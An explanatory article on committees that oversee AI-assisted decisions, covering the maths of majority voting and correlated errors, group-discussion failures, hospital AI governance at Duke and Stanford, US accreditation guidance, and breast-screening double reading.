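# Oversight committees for AI-assisted decisions in healthcare and security

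## What these committees do, and when a group should judge better than one person

An oversight committee for AI-assisted decisions checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends, or decides whether an organisation may use the system at all. Some committees are two people comparing photographs, while others are standing boards of lawyers, clinicians, engineers and members of the public. Hospitals, police forces and defence ministries set them up partly because they believe several people will catch errors that one person would miss. This belief can be stated precisely in mathematical terms, and it holds only under conditions that real committees often fail to meet.

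In an AI-assisted decision, people see an AI system's output, can reject it, and make the final decision themselves. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar description. A radiologist who reads a scan with a software score beside it makes such a decision, but a car that brakes by itself does not. In individual review, one person checks the output and decides alone. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions study individual review, as the paper points out, although groups such as juries and admissions committees make many real decisions.

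### Ruling on cases and ruling on tools

A case panel reviews individual AI-assisted decisions. In healthcare, breast-screening specialists form a case panel when they decide together whether to recall a woman for further tests after software has marked her mammogram. In security, two police examiners may each compare a face from a camera with the candidate a facial recognition system returned, before officers act on the match.

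A governance committee is a standing group that decides, or advises on, which AI tools an organisation may use, on what terms, and when to stop using them. Examples include a hospital committee that considers whether wards may use software to predict sepsis, and the ethics committee that examines West Midlands Police's plans for new data tools. Some committees make binding decisions and can block a tool, while others can only make recommendations.

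Researchers can count a case panel's errors because the panel answers the same sort of question hundreds or thousands of times, and later events often show whether it was right. For example, a biopsy may find cancer, or a suspect may turn out to have been in another city. A governance committee's judgment is harder to check. It answers a few dissimilar questions a year, and later events cannot settle the many that depend partly on values, such as how much surveillance a city should accept.

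The mathematics of group accuracy also fits case panels better than governance committees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by a standard independent of how the group decides. Philosophers disagree about whether moral and political questions meet that condition. Some of a governance committee's questions clearly do, such as whether a tool misses more tumours in one group of patients than in another, but they are only part of its work.

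### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Anyone who reviews AI output can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and is measured by the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers follow. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right, and is measured by the share of correct recommendations that reviewers do not follow. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a yes-or-no question, using invented figures for one reviewer and 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them correct.

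| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (800 cases) | Correct decision: 720 | Under-reliance: 80 |
| AI is wrong (200 cases) | Over-reliance: 120 | Correct decision: 80 |

This reviewer rejected 80 of the AI's 800 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and accepted 120 of its 200 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%. The reviewer also corrected the other 80 wrong answers, so the final decisions are right in 800 cases out of 1,000, the same as the AI alone. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss both the corrections and the new errors, and conclude that the reviewer made no difference. The rate of agreement with the AI, 84%, would be no more informative.

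Yet researchers most often measure accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. They also point out that the four-way table doesn't show whether a reviewer who followed correct advice would have reached the same answer unaided. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants answer first, then see the advice and revise if they wished. A panel can do the same by having members write down a view before anyone opens the AI output. The figures from these experiments need some caution, since 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or online workers, whose habits may differ from those of radiologists or detectives.

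### The majority formula

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority should be right more often than one judge. Suppose that three reviewers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and they are independent, meaning that one reviewer's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³. It is also right if exactly two are. Any of the three can be the one who errs, and each of those possibilities has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). Together:

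P(majority is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, a little over eight percentage points better than one reviewer. If each is right only 40% of the time, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If each is right half the time, so is the majority. Both the gain and the loss are larger with five reviewers, whose majority is right with probability 0.837 in the first case and 0.317 in the second.

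The gain is also smaller than people may expect. Three independent, equally good reviewers always add less than ten percentage points to the accuracy of one, and the gain is largest when each is right about 79% of the time.

In AI oversight, *p* depends on whether the AI is right. The reviewer in the table was right 90% of the time when the AI was right, and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose three such reviewers judge independently in each kind of case and the majority decides. On the 800 correct recommendations, the panel decides correctly about 778 times, up from 720 for the single reviewer. On the 200 wrong ones, it follows the AI about 130 times, up from 120. Total accuracy rises from 80% to almost 85%, but over-reliance gets worse, so an organisation that convened the panel to catch the AI's mistakes would catch fewer of them.

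The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general condition behind this result. If the factors that sway everyone at once vary from case to case, members need to do better than a coin toss in each type of case, not just on average. People are right more often than not across large, mixed sets of questions, but most are wrong on some narrow sets, such as trials in which an honest-seeming witness lies. Cases in which an AI makes a confident but mistaken recommendation may well be another such set.

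### When reviewers err together

Correlated errors are mistakes that reviewers share because they saw the same material or influenced one another. If the three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time all follow one member in half the cases, the panel is right 70% of the time in those cases and 78.4% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 74.2%, so half the gain over a single reviewer is lost, even though three people still sign every decision.

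*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a related model in which an outside opinion leader decides first and each voter separately copies the leader with some fixed probability. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes equals the square of that probability. Three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, and who each copy such a leader half the time, again produce a majority that is right 74.2% of the time. The correlation between two of their votes is 0.25, compared with 0.5 when all three follow one member together in half the cases. The same loss of accuracy can therefore occur with quite different levels of correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) also cites work by Kaniovski in which identical correlations between pairs of voters go with very different majority accuracies. An auditor therefore cannot determine how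 accurate a panel is from how often pairs of reviewers agree.

Keeping reviewers apart and their votes secret stops them from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that the votes are then independent in the sense the formula needs. Common causes can also make votes correlated, such as the same witness report, the same training and concepts, or even the same noise or heat in the room. In AI-assisted decisions, the most obvious common cause is the AI output, which every reviewer sees.

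Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a panel is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a unanimous panel looks the same from outside whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Their subject is a person consulting several AI systems, but the arithmetic applies to any set of judges. Three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously in 37% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 93% of the time. If they all follow one member in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, they agree in 68.5% of cases, but are right in only 76% of those. People seem to adjust badly for this. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

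Some disagreement is therefore a healthy sign. The independent panel would split two to one in 63% of its cases. A panel that almost never splits may have easy cases or very good members, and Sasahara and colleagues advise allowing for both before attributing the agreement to dependence between members. If neither explains it, the members are probably not judging separately.

### How real groups fall short

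Most committees talk before they vote, but the formula does not account for discussion. In principle, discussion can lead to a better decision than a vote alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in favor, so all three would vote to convict. If they pooled what they know, they would have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones and would acquit. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the group can find the better answer only by combining its members' information.

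Groups are poor at finding information that only some of their members hold. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points against four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, though the group together still held all eight. The researchers told everyone that other members might have different information. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information.

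Discussion did not correct the distortion. In one of the two divided conditions, support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus explain that a fact is more likely to come up when four people know it than when one does, and that people tend to mention what supports the view they already hold. On a committee that reviews AI output, everyone knows the recommendation, but only the ward nurse remembers certain things about the patient, or only the local officer remembers certain things about the street.

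The result has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies of this kind and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with fully shared information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with a financial incentive to choose well still mostly chose the inferior option. People may choose wrongly even after seeing all the information. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information and then a transcript of a discussion that included all the facts, and most still missed the correct answer because they judged the new facts in light of their first preference.

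Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of decisions in three-person groups depended only on how much unshared information the members discussed, which is somewhat encouraging for committee chairs. Jarrett (2009), summarising an analysis of 4,795 groups for the British Psychological Society, reports that groups did better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of opinion, which favours case panels over governance committees.

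Pressure to agree is a better-known explanation of group failure, but the evidence for it is weaker. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, popularized the term groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of close-knit groups come to value unanimity over a realistic assessment of the alternatives, so they keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. His main evidence came from American foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis knew how each case had ended when he chose it, so hindsight may have biased his analysis. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly declassified documents, and gave more weight to the presidents' political calculations and less to group dynamics. Laboratory tests have not consistently found that close-knit groups make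 worse decisions.

Groups tend to end where most of their members began, whether or not they are close-knit. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, who assigned students to groups mostly at random, 25 groups started with three members favoring one candidate and one favoring another. Of these, 24 chose the majority's candidate. Collecting members' views before the discussion may therefore matter more than recruiting brave dissenters. A dissenter still helps, because a single break in unanimity can substantially reduce the pressure on everyone else, according to research that Sasahara and colleagues cite.

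Social loafing is doing less checking because someone else is also responsible for it. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes it as the difference between the effort people make alone and the effort they make in a group, and gives the tug of war as an example. Members of such groups share the responsibility for failure, so nobody can blame any one of them. A tug of war is very different from a face match or a mammogram, and the size of the effect in those tasks is an open question, but it would not need to be large to cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. If one of three independent reviewers stays at 70% accuracy while the other two relax and slip to 60%, the majority is right 69.6% of the time, so the organisation is paying three people for a slightly worse result than the careful reviewer would produce alone.

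A group has single-source dependence when its members all judge from material supplied by one of them. The Birmingham safety group was in this position when its members assessed a football match largely from what the police told them. Better discussion can bring out the missing facts in a hidden profile, where information is divided among members, but when everything comes from one source, the other members may have nothing to add, however open the discussion.

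Adding members doesn't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem for groups whose evidence is sometimes misleading, and concludes that "the group cannot beat the facts". If the file is misleading in one case out of ten, even an unlimited number of reviewers will be right in at most nine. In the tenth case, each additional reviewer makes the wrong verdict more likely. Calling a second source may help more than adding several members.

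### Reasons other than accuracy

Organisations also convene committees for purposes other than accuracy, such as legitimacy, so even worse arithmetic would not be decisive against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a body tends to be right from whether the people it affects have a fair part in its decisions. It reports an argument by the philosopher David Estlund that those left out are owed reasons for being ruled by others. A police force that puts residents on an ethics committee is responding to that kind of demand, and need not believe that residents estimate error rates better than engineers do.

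Another purpose of these committees is to combine different kinds of expertise. Few people understand all of a tool's statistics, the law that governs it and the ward or street where staff will use it. People with different training may also make different mistakes, as the majority formula requires. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* cites a result by Ladha that groups whose errors tend to offset one another can raise majority accuracy even if some voters are poorly informed. But members who know less about a question can make a vote less accurate. In the experiments that *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses, deciding together helped pairs of similar ability but hurt pairs of unequal ability. It therefore makes more sense to have the statistician answer for the statistics and the lawyer for the law than to give every member an equal vote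 on every question.

Organisations also want a record of who decided, so that a patient, a court or an inspector can later ask why. Researchers know little about how people divide responsibility between themselves and an AI system; Chiang and colleagues found relatively few experiments on it. The form of the record probably matters. Minutes that record only that "the committee agreed" spread responsibility across the whole group, which may encourage the loafing described above. If the record includes each member's own judgement, dated before the discussion, people can question that member about it, and the organisation can check later whether its reviewers were independent.

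## Hospital committees that approve and monitor AI tools

A hospital governance committee decides what evidence a tool's supporters must produce before wards may use it, and who switches it off if it stops working. Two American health systems have published unusually detailed accounts of how they do this. Duke Health, in North Carolina, calls its programme Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Stanford Health Care, in California, assesses proposed tools using a process called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable models". Both are academic centres with data scientists on staff, so they are a poor guide to what a typical hospital does.

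Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke created its programme because hospitals were deploying many prediction models without clearly understanding their clinical or operational effects, and often without a monitoring plan that could detect signs of danger.

### Members and powers

Michael Pencina, the medical school's vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer, chair Duke's committee. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 members in all. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring, and their chairs sit on the main committee. The regulatory chairs are the head of regulatory affairs, a university lawyer and the director of the institutional review board (IRB), which approves research on human subjects.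 A biostatistician and a data scientist from obstetrics and gynaecology chair the evaluation subcommittee. The other members include leaders from nursing, surgery and innovation, but nobody is listed as a patient or community representative.

Stanford separates the people who assess a tool from the people who decide on it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a data science team that coordinates each assessment, with clinicians, financial analysts, ethicists and IT staff each responsible for one part. The team sends its report to an executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders, which meets monthly to review these assessments. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, has said that senior executives attend the governance committees instead of sending delegates (Healthcare Innovation, *Stanford Health Care Focuses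 on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*, 2026).

Stanford's executive committee is formally advisory. It recommends which tools should advance, and the hospital's IT department secures approval for new projects and allocates resources to them. But a recommendation brings computing infrastructure, technical staff and money, so a clinician whose tool isn't recommended would probably struggle to proceed. Duke's process looks closer to binding. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of governance frameworks, describes Duke's checkpoints as regulatory stop points and reports that the framework covered 52 models when Duke published it in 2022. Duke's reviewers may also require an IRB-approved protocol before a tool goes into clinical use.

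Executives who all read the same team's report are close to depending on a single source. The risk is greater because a tool's inventors or vendor often propose it and supply much of the information about it. Stanford's process has two safeguards. The ethics team interviews clinicians and patient representatives as well as developers, and the data science team plans a trial on Stanford's own patients before anyone acts on the tool's output.

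### From proposal to retirement

Stanford requires a formal review of proposed AI uses, according to *Our Process* by HEAL-AI, the Stanford laboratory that carries out the ethics part of the review. The review begins when a clinician, researcher or vendor brings a proposal to the data science team. Duke's process starts with registering the tool. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* lists clear ownership and early alignment with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, among the benefits of registration.

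The first stage at Stanford assesses whether a tool is worth having. One of the first six proposals was a risk score for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. The score would identify patients for referral to a specialist clinic. The team drew a diagram of each step from score to referral, then simulated the workflow to estimate how much good the score could do. The simulation accounts for staff capacity, which accuracy figures leave out. As a hypothetical example, if the score flags 40 patients in a week and the clinic has ten free appointments, 30 patients have to wait, however accurate the score is.

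Financial analysts then compare costs with and without the tool, including the cost of the staff who must act on it. Finally, the ethics team looks for conflicts between what developers, clinicians and patients want. The arterial disease project aimed to reduce missed diagnoses among women and non-white patients, but the data suggested that most of the patients it reached would be white. The table gives the results for all six proposals.

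| Proposed tool | Patients a year | Projected finances | Outcome when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Advanced to implementation |
| Better documentation and coding of inpatient care | About 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Advanced to implementation |
| Estimating coronary artery calcium from CT scans | About 5,800 | Self-sustaining | Had not advanced |
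| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | Had not advanced; required full-time nurses |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | Not recommended; too few patients for the cost |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | Had not advanced; missed cases would be costly |

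Callahan and colleagues stress that a tool doesn't have to pay for itself to be approved, but none of the three tools that needed outside support had advanced. Most of the stated reasons concern money and scale. The model's mistakes are a factor only in the sepsis case, where they are treated as a cost. At this stage the committee seems mainly to screen investments, so the number of tools it refuses would be a poor measure of how many AI errors it catches.

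Hospitals don't fully review every proposal. When Stanford considered using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to draft replies to patients' messages, the team examined only the ethical questions before allowing a pilot. Duke has a fast track with a shorter list of required evidence. The first American health system to earn certification for its AI governance instead scores each proposed tool using a weighted risk assessment across 12 areas, according to Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*.

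Tools that pass the first stage go on to local testing, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Davis (2026) describes a well-known example in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*. Many hospitals adopted a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported much better performance.

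Stanford tests a tool first on historical data and then in a silent deployment. In the intensive care unit, for example, a sepsis model would run on every new patient, but staff would see no alerts. The team checks whether the inputs and outputs match those in the historical data and whether they drift during the trial. Duke also has a silent phase, the second of four, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. A silent trial gives a governance committee predictions that it would otherwise lack and can check against later events, but it can't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts. To test that, Stanford plans a "loud deployment", in which staff act on the output for a fixed period, sometimes with random assignment, while the team measures patient outcomes and staff behaviour.

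Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for the fast track, gives an idea of what a committee sees before it approves a tool. Applicants should describe the likely harm from false alarms, missed cases and invented output, and summarise a test on a small, representative group of patients, such as a review of their charts. They also supply training materials, a fact sheet for users and a monitoring plan. The plan sets out how often someone will check the tool, which measures of performance and fairness they will use, and under what conditions Duke will update or withdraw the tool. At a later checkpoint, applicants report how the tool has performed and whether staff use it.

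It makes sense to agree on the conditions for withdrawing a tool before launch, when nobody has yet built a routine around it or staked a reputation on it. Stanford's assessments include a plan for updating or retiring each model, which may set a minimum performance below which the team retrains it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford has since extended this into a monitoring framework. Staff monitor whether the system is running as intended, how well the model performs and how it affects care, and the framework commits the hospital to specific actions when they find a problem. Without such a commitment, performance can decline for months while everyone who sees the dashboard assumes that someone else is dealing with it.

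Stanford's reviews take about two months each. Callahan and colleagues had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, and used Little's law to work out that they needed to run two at once. Under this law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. They also cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a hospital's workflow, which helps explain why they consider two months of checking worthwhile.

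### A new committee, an old one or several

Hospitals can arrange this work in three main ways. One, used at Duke, is a dedicated committee. It concentrates scarce skills, applies the same standards to every department and can keep a single register of tools. However, applicants have another body to satisfy, and a department in a hurry may be tempted to bypass it.

Other hospitals can expand an existing committee. Many were governing computerised alerts and reminders long before the current wave of AI. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, a study of community settings published in 2012, found that the more experienced sites had several layers of committees that mixed clinicians, administrators and technical staff, and called in task forces of clinical experts when needed. Such a committee already understands how alerts interrupt a ward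 round, but it may have no one who can judge a validation study. Its agenda may also be full. The study's interviewees described setting priorities as one of the hardest parts of the job.

The third arrangement divides review among existing bodies. The privacy office examines the data, the security team checks the software, the IRB reviews any research, and the quality department evaluates the results. Each body has its own expertise and often its own legal powers, and the hospital avoids creating a new body that would compete with them. However, each may approve its own part without anyone deciding whether the tool as a whole is a good idea.

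In practice, hospitals mix these arrangements. Stanford has a dedicated assessment team, but its ordinary IT governance makes the final allocation. Stanford also chose not to have a chief AI officer. At a January 2026 webinar covered by Healthcare Innovation, Sharp said that one person is responsible for knowing what good data science is, while deciding how to use AI is everybody's job. Sharp's argument is based on expertise and commitment rather than accuracy.

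### The 2025 guidance and the 2026 certification

The most influential American guidance on these committees is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025. The Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, wrote it with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry members. The two organisations ask hospitals to act on seven matters: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training.

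The guidance recommends a formal governance structure, a designated leader with technical expertise, and regular reports to the hospital's board. It suggests drawing members from executives, compliance, IT, safety, clinical practice, cybersecurity and the people a tool affects, including patients. The structure "does not need to be its own standalone team", and where possible hospitals should monitor tools through their existing quality, safety and compliance bodies. All three arrangements can therefore meet the guidance.

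The Joint Commission and CHAI propose that hospitals base their monitoring of an AI tool on how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. Hospitals would check a tool that drives clinical decisions more often than one that helps with paperwork. The two organisations also want hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them.

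Some of the wording in the Joint Commission's guidance leaves the hardest choices to each hospital. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) note that it advises hospitals to tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Physicians don't usually seek consent for each device they use, and the guidance doesn't settle whether AI is different. The scholars also note that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. The guidance may still matter in court, because judges consider respected guidance when they assess negligence. A hospital that ignored it could be at a disadvantage, and a doctor facing a lawsuit could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool.

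In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. The commission certifies organisations rather than tools, and assesses them on governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training (Joint Commission, 2026). A certificate therefore means that a hospital has suitable procedures, not that any particular model there works. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026).

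Hackensack already had a series of AI governance committees before certification, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, and applicants must have responsible-use processes before they apply. BENZAIT, a company that helps run the programme, told Biz New Orleans that certification took three weeks but that the framework behind it had been in use for four years. Preparing for certification led the health system to add rules on what to tell patients, how to monitor tools and how to report safety problems, and to set up separate reviews for generative AI and for AI agents that act on their own. BENZAIT plans to sell governance software, so it has a commercial interest in other hospitals wanting the same certificate.

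### What the surveys count

Most large American health systems now seem to have an AI committee, but fewer have the procedures that would make it effective. In 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), a professional association, and Censinet, a company that sells risk-management products to hospitals, surveyed US health systems. Davis reports that 84% had some form of AI steering committee, 59% had a formal process for evaluating new tools, and 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in use. At least a quarter of the systems therefore had a committee but no formal evaluation process.

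These figures may be unreliable, because Davis gives them second-hand in a book he says he researched and drafted with the help of language models, and Censinet benefits if hospitals believe their oversight has gaps. The 10% figure also counts only automated inventories, which excludes hospitals that keep a complete list of their tools in a spreadsheet, so the share of hospitals that know what they are running could be a good deal higher.

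Palmieri and colleagues cite a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, which found that 61% of hospitals using AI had validated it locally for accuracy and 44% had evaluated it for bias on their own data. More than half had not checked whether their tools worked equally well for different groups of their own patients. The percentages don't show how demanding the tests were, or what the hospitals did when a tool performed poorly.

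Percentages of this kind also cannot show whether committees make care safer. Hospitals with committees are probably larger and richer than those without, and have more data scientists, so they might have fewer AI errors even if their committees did nothing. They might also report more errors because they look harder for them. A fair test would follow similar hospitals as some of them introduced a committee, and compare errors and patient outcomes before and after. Researchers could also give committees and individual reviewers the same proposals, including some for tools with known defects, and compare how many defects each group found.

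Counts of a committee's decisions are limited evidence of how well it oversees AI tools. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* gives one large health system's own record of ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications, all of which the paper calls successful. Retirement there means removing a tool because staff no longer need it, not because of errors or poor performance, so the two retirements are not examples of the committee catching a dangerous tool. The decision not to deploy might be one, but the low number of refusals could mean that the proposals were good, that weak ones dropped out before the committee saw them, or that the committee was too lenient.

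The frameworks that hospitals copy from also have little evidence behind them. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) screened about 9,200 database records, along with websites and reference lists, and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare. All 19 emphasise multidisciplinary bodies, but only six came from primary research. On a seven-point quality scale, 14 scored three or lower for the methods used to develop them, and 17 did so for practical matters such as the resources they would require. The frameworks' agreement on multidisciplinary bodies is weaker support than it seems, because later frameworks may have borrowed from earlier ones.

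Frameworks for putting clinical AI into practice are weakest on what happens after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that Khan and colleagues analyzed 25 frameworks and found planning in 84% of them but improvement after deployment in only 24%. Coverage looks better in Alami and colleagues' sample, where 16 of 19 frameworks address maintenance and monitoring in some form. The results may differ because a framework can include monitoring without explaining how a hospital should improve a failing tool.

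### Queues, overlaps and updates

Queues are the most predictable problem, because they grow whenever proposals arrive faster than the team can assess them. Stanford could complete 12 assessments a year, counting each of the three stages separately, which would take four tools through all three stages if every proposal succeeded. But if only a third pass the first stage, as with the first six proposals, each successful tool needs five assessments. Three are first-stage assessments, including two for tools that go no further, and the other two are the successful tool's second and third stages. Stanford would then complete two or three tools a year, below its target of three to five.

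The usual remedy is to sort proposals before the committee sees them. Davis reports that Vanderbilt University's medical centre uses a structured intake form for this. Stanford's partial assessment and Duke's fast track have a similar effect. Sorting is risky because someone must judge a tool harmless before anyone has studied it closely. A message-drafting tool, for example, may be mistaken for office software even though it could give a patient bad advice.

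Overlap with privacy, security and ethics review creates delay even when no body is overworked. Suppose four bodies each meet once a month, on unrelated dates, and each approves a tool at the first meeting after receiving it. If the tool goes to them one after another, it waits half a month on average for each, or two months in all. If it goes to all four at once, it waits only for the last of the four meetings, which takes about 24 days on average. When the bodies review in parallel, one may waste time on a tool another rejects, but they also see each other's questions sooner.

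Duke reduces the overlap by having its IRB director and a university lawyer help lead the regulatory subcommittee, so a conflict between the AI review and research ethics can come up early. According to TechTarget, the Joint Commission requires health systems with several hospitals or physician groups to have a single entity manage AI activities before they can apply for certification. That should at least keep two hospitals in one network from unknowingly reaching opposite conclusions about the same tool.

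Vendors can update a product between committee meetings, so the validation results the committee relied on may no longer apply to the version in use. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to set up channels through which vendors report changes to the people monitoring a tool, so that an update can prompt an unscheduled check. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes a stricter approach, in which each hospital keeps its own record of the version in use and reassesses a tool after changes to its version, its data or the patients it serves. The hospital would then not rely entirely on the vendor to report changes, but someone would have to decide quickly which updates are minor. A committee that meets monthly can't do that well, so it needs to give the job to a named person and agree on the rules in advance.

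Some AI never reaches the committee. According to Davis, Epic has built AI into its records software at thousands of hospitals, most of which never had to decide whether to buy it. A committee that reviews only purchase requests will miss such features, which is the strongest practical argument for an inventory. Tools adopted before the committee existed pose a similar problem. The health system that reported ten deployments used a shortened review to bring its existing applications under the new rules.

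After approval, it is often unclear who owns a tool. The committee has moved on to the next proposal, the clinical department assumes that IT is watching the software, and IT assumes that clinicians would notice bad advice. This is social loafing across departments. Before launch, Stanford names a representative of the clinical service, a person responsible for the budget and a person responsible for the computing as owners. According to Davis, Duke assigns a clinical owner and a technical one. Each owner has a separate job, since overlapping duties could recreate the confusion. Hospitals still have to decide which owner can switch the tool off at night without waiting for the others.

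The burden is greatest for small hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that many are in rural areas with little money. These hospitals tend to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may be unable to audit a tool independently for bias. Even with more money, they would have too few patients to evaluate some tools quickly. A hospital that treats 20 cases of sepsis a year would need several years to measure a sepsis model's accuracy with any precision, and far longer to compare its accuracy across ethnic groups.

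The Joint Commission decided against separate certifications for large and small institutions, but said it would consider an applicant's size and resources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. CHAI has also published governance playbooks on oversight committees, risk assessment and vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The playbooks save drafting time, but a small hospital must still find people to do the work. Shared software may help small hospitals more than playbooks do. Peter Embi and colleagues at Vanderbilt have built an open-source platform for monitoring algorithms after deployment and are forming a group of health systems to use and refine it, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. If small hospitals also pooled their results, they could reach sample sizes that none of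 them has alone.

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work separately. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies rather than examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no equivalent agency. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics worry that a coalition with heavy industry membership would entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. A central laboratory could establish whether a model works at all and publish its error rates for different groups of patients. It couldn't have predicted how the sepsis model would perform on the University of Michigan's patients, so hospitals would still need some local testing, although a much smaller committee could manage it.

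## Breast-screening panels that review what the AI flags

A committee like those at Duke or Stanford may approve a mammography tool once, but someone then has to decide about every woman whose images the tool marks as suspicious. In many European screening programmes, case panels that existed long before the software make these decisions. The panels often have only two or three members, and in some places one senior reader decides alone. Yet they provide the largest body of evidence on how groups handle AI output.

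### Double reading and arbitration

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In double reading, two trained readers examine the images, and each decides whether the woman needs further tests. If both clear her, she receives a normal result. If either thinks she needs more tests, her case may go to arbitration, in which colleagues review the images and decide whether to recall her. A recalled woman has more detailed imaging, often with ultrasound, and a biopsy if doctors remain suspicious. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

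Programmes differ in who arbitrates. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, any two available radiologists discuss each case, whether or not they were the original readers. In Germany, both original readers attend a consensus conference with a head radiologist, and other colleagues can join. In England, 22 of the 33 centres in one large study used a consensus process and 11 used a third reader, according to *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

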